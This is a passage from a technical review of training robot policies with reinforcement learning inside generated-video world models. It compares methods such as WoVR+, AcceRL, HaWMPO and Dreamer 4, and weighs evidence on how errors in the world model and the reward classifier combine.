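| Start at the beginning, reward for the whole task | 10 |
| Start at the beginning, reward for each stage | 11 |
| Start near one critical moment, as in WoVR | 10 |
| Start at each stage as often as the policy normally reaches it | 4 |
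| Start at each stage equally often | 15 |

The rise from 6 to 15 is unlikely to be chance, but with 20 trials, chance could easily explain the gap between 10 and 15. Short rollouts are not enough by themselves. The fifth version used the same stage starts and classifiers as the best version but gave the last stage less practice, and it completed that stage in only 4 of 18 attempts.

On six other real tasks, WoVR+ raised average success from 39.2% to 55.8% after one round of data collection. Its classifiers stay fixed during training in generated video, so they are not corrected if the policy starts producing frames unlike their training data. *AcceRL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by regularly retraining both the video generator and the reward model on new real trajectories. It also rewards the *change* in the predicted probability of success from one frame to the next. Without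 discounting, these changes add up to the difference between the last prediction and the first, so a policy cannot build up reward by staying in a frame that the reward model overrates.

### Discounting unreliable video

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, use something closer to an uncertainty penalty. They first replay recorded actions in the video generator and compare each eight-frame clip with what the camera recorded. The comparison combines image features, depth, motion and image quality into a score from 0 to 1, with higher values for less reliable clips. A separate network then learns to predict this score, $H$, without seeing the real recording, so it also works on new behaviour. During policy training, the reward $R$ from the classifier becomes

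$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)\,R,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the discount.

The network's predicted score was good at detecting errors that people could see. People had marked 18 of 50 clips as unrealistic. When one of these was paired with one of the other clips, the network gave the unrealistic clip the higher score 94% of the time. Image quality alone did worse than chance, so a sharp clip isn't necessarily accurate.

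GRPO weakens the discount by dividing the rewards in a group by their spread. Suppose $\alpha=0.3$ and one of eight rollouts ends in a false success with $H=0.9$. Its reward falls from 1 to 0.73, but if the other seven fail, dividing by the spread exactly cancels the reduction. If another rollout in the group succeeds with $H=0.1$, its reward is 0.97, and the false success still gets 68% as much weight as the real one. As long as $\alpha$ is at most 1, an unreliable success never scores below a failure, whereas a subtracted penalty, as in MOPO, could push it below.

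HaWMPO raised average success on three LIBERO suites from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 56.8% for WMPO and 60.9% for WoVR without its refresh step. All methods trained for 200 steps. WoVR reached only 49.6% on the Object suite, although Jiang and colleagues report 76.2% there for a version that also had no refresh. The comparison therefore shows that the discount helped under this training schedule, but not that HaWMPO is better than a fully trained WoVR.

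The effect depended on the suite and on $\alpha$:

| Suite | No discount | $\alpha=0.3$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% | Lower than at 0.3 |
| Object | 49.6% | 52.2% | Lower than at 0.3 |
| Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% | 66.2% |

The main results list 61.6% for Goal, while the test of different values of $\alpha$ gives 66.2%. Chen and colleagues write both that they chose $\alpha$ separately for each suite and that they fixed it at 0.3. The main results match the fixed value. Using $\alpha=1$ for Goal would raise the average to 65.2%, but they found that setting by measuring success in LIBERO itself.

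On a real robot, HaWMPO raised average success on two tasks from 67.5% to 80.0%, and WoVR reached 72.5%. Each policy had 20 trials per task, so HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and the initial policy in 27. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in four, so this is only weak evidence that HaWMPO improved the policy.

The discount accounts for errors in the simulator but not for the classifier's uncertainty. If a generated clip is accurate, $H$ is close to 0, so a failure that the classifier mistakes for a success earns almost the full reward. The discount helps when the classifier misreads a strange picture, since $H$ should then be high. The two-penalty objective that Pace and colleagues analyse would also subtract a penalty for disagreement among several classifiers.

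Li, Lin and colleagues' judge shows one way to be cautious about the reward. It gives no reward if the task failed or if the video doesn't show something essential, such as whether the gripper touched the object. They used it to train video generators, not robot policies. Combining such a rule with HaWMPO's discount would make the agent cautious about both the reward model and the world model.

### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

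WoVR, WoVR+ and AcceRL all need real trajectories from the policy they are improving. Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025) learned to play Minecraft from recordings alone, and was the first agent to obtain diamonds without practising in the game. It clearly outperformed an earlier offline agent from OpenAI while using a hundredth of the data, and also outperformed methods that only imitate human players.

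*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, describes in its later version how Dreamer 4's world model learned from 2,500 hours of human play, recorded with keyboard and mouse actions but no rewards. The reward functions came from other information stored with the same recordings. Because both models learned from the same play, their errors are likely to coincide.

The policy begins by imitating the human players and then improves through practice in the world model. Its first imagined games therefore resemble play that both models have seen. According to the overview, training succeeded without any real practice because a powerful world model and a large, varied dataset made the simulator accurate enough. Agents with fewer recordings, such as most robots, have less protection from model errors.

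A policy that starts from imitation can still drift away later, so HaWMPO's training objective also penalises KL divergence from a reference policy. Like other methods that keep a policy near familiar behaviour, this gives some protection against errors in both the reward model and the world model.

### Separating the two errors

No published study appears to have trained robot policies with all four combinations of true or learned rewards and true or learned dynamics, but two studies from 2026 come close.

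*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies in two video world models with three judges. The weaker world model was trained without data from the test tasks, and the better one was also trained on ten demonstrations per suite. The weakest judge was a classifier trained on the same demonstrations. The others were a general vision-language model and Robometer, a reward model trained on robot data that included the test suites. The table gives average success on LIBERO, where the initial policy reached 43.4%.

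| Judge | Weaker world model | Better world model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on ten demonstrations | 31.7% | 40.0% |
| General vision-language model | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Robometer | 50.6% | 53.2% |

Training with the weakest judge made the policy worse in both world models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a classifier trained only on expert demonstrations, which therefore misjudged the generator's imperfect images.

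The table also allows a rough test of whether errors in the judge and the world model compound. Compared with using the vision-language model in the better world model, switching only to the weakest judge lowers the average by 14.5 points, and switching only to the weaker world model lowers it by 5.1. Making both changes lowers it by 22.8 points, 3.2 more than the sum of the separate losses. The extra loss was 12.2 points on the Object suite and about 5 on Goal and on Long, but on Spatial the combined loss was 9.6 points smaller than the sum. Each average comes from 2,000 test episodes, so the 3.2-point difference has a standard error of about 2 points from chance in the tests, before counting any variation between training runs. The result suggests that the errors compound, but it is far from conclusive.

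Wang and colleagues also tested a check for false successes. Whenever the judge reports a success, the generator replays the same actions with new random noise, and training discards the rollout if the judge calls the second video a failure. If a false success appears in 30% of replays and a real one in 90%, requiring two successes in a row reduces these rates to 9% and 81%. But a false success that appears 95% of the time still passes 90% of the time. The check therefore works well on random errors but poorly on systematic ones. With the vision-language model as judge, the check raised average success from 49.4% to 52.3% in the weaker world model and from 54.5% to 57.1% in the better one.

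Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, measured the judge's accuracy instead of the policy's. For each starting point in LIBERO, a reward model had to pick the best of five short action sequences, each lasting at most 0.4 seconds. They trained three versions that received the same starting image, instruction and actions but different video:

| Video available to the reward model | Best sequence picked |
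|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Generated | 33.1% |
| Recorded | 50.5% |

Even with recorded video, the reward model picked a worse sequence about half the time, so its errors are large. Performance fell another 17 points when generated video replaced recorded video, even though the clips were too short for simulator errors to accumulate much. The experiment did not test a perfect judge on generated video, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the loss comes from the interaction between reward model errors and simulator errors.

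Always choosing the sequence that the reward model scored highest raised the average quality of the real executions slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460 on a scale from 0 to 1. This replaced the existing sequence in 310 of 384 cases, but the new sequence was actually worse in 219 of them. Kong and colleagues therefore trained a second network to detect sequences that score well in generated video but turn out badly when the robot carries them out. Together with a rule that the new sequence must score clearly higher, this check reduced replacements to 111, of which 59 were worse.

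They then trained policies to imitate the real executions of the chosen sequences. Average success was 73.25% with the existing sequences, 74.23% with the highest-scoring ones, 74.78% when replacements also had to score clearly higher, and 76.25% when the second network was also used. This network estimates the combined error of the simulator and the judge, so it avoids the double counting that can occur with two separate penalties. But it was trained on part of a set of 32,000 generated videos paired with real executions of the same actions. An offline learner has such pairs only for actions already recorded.
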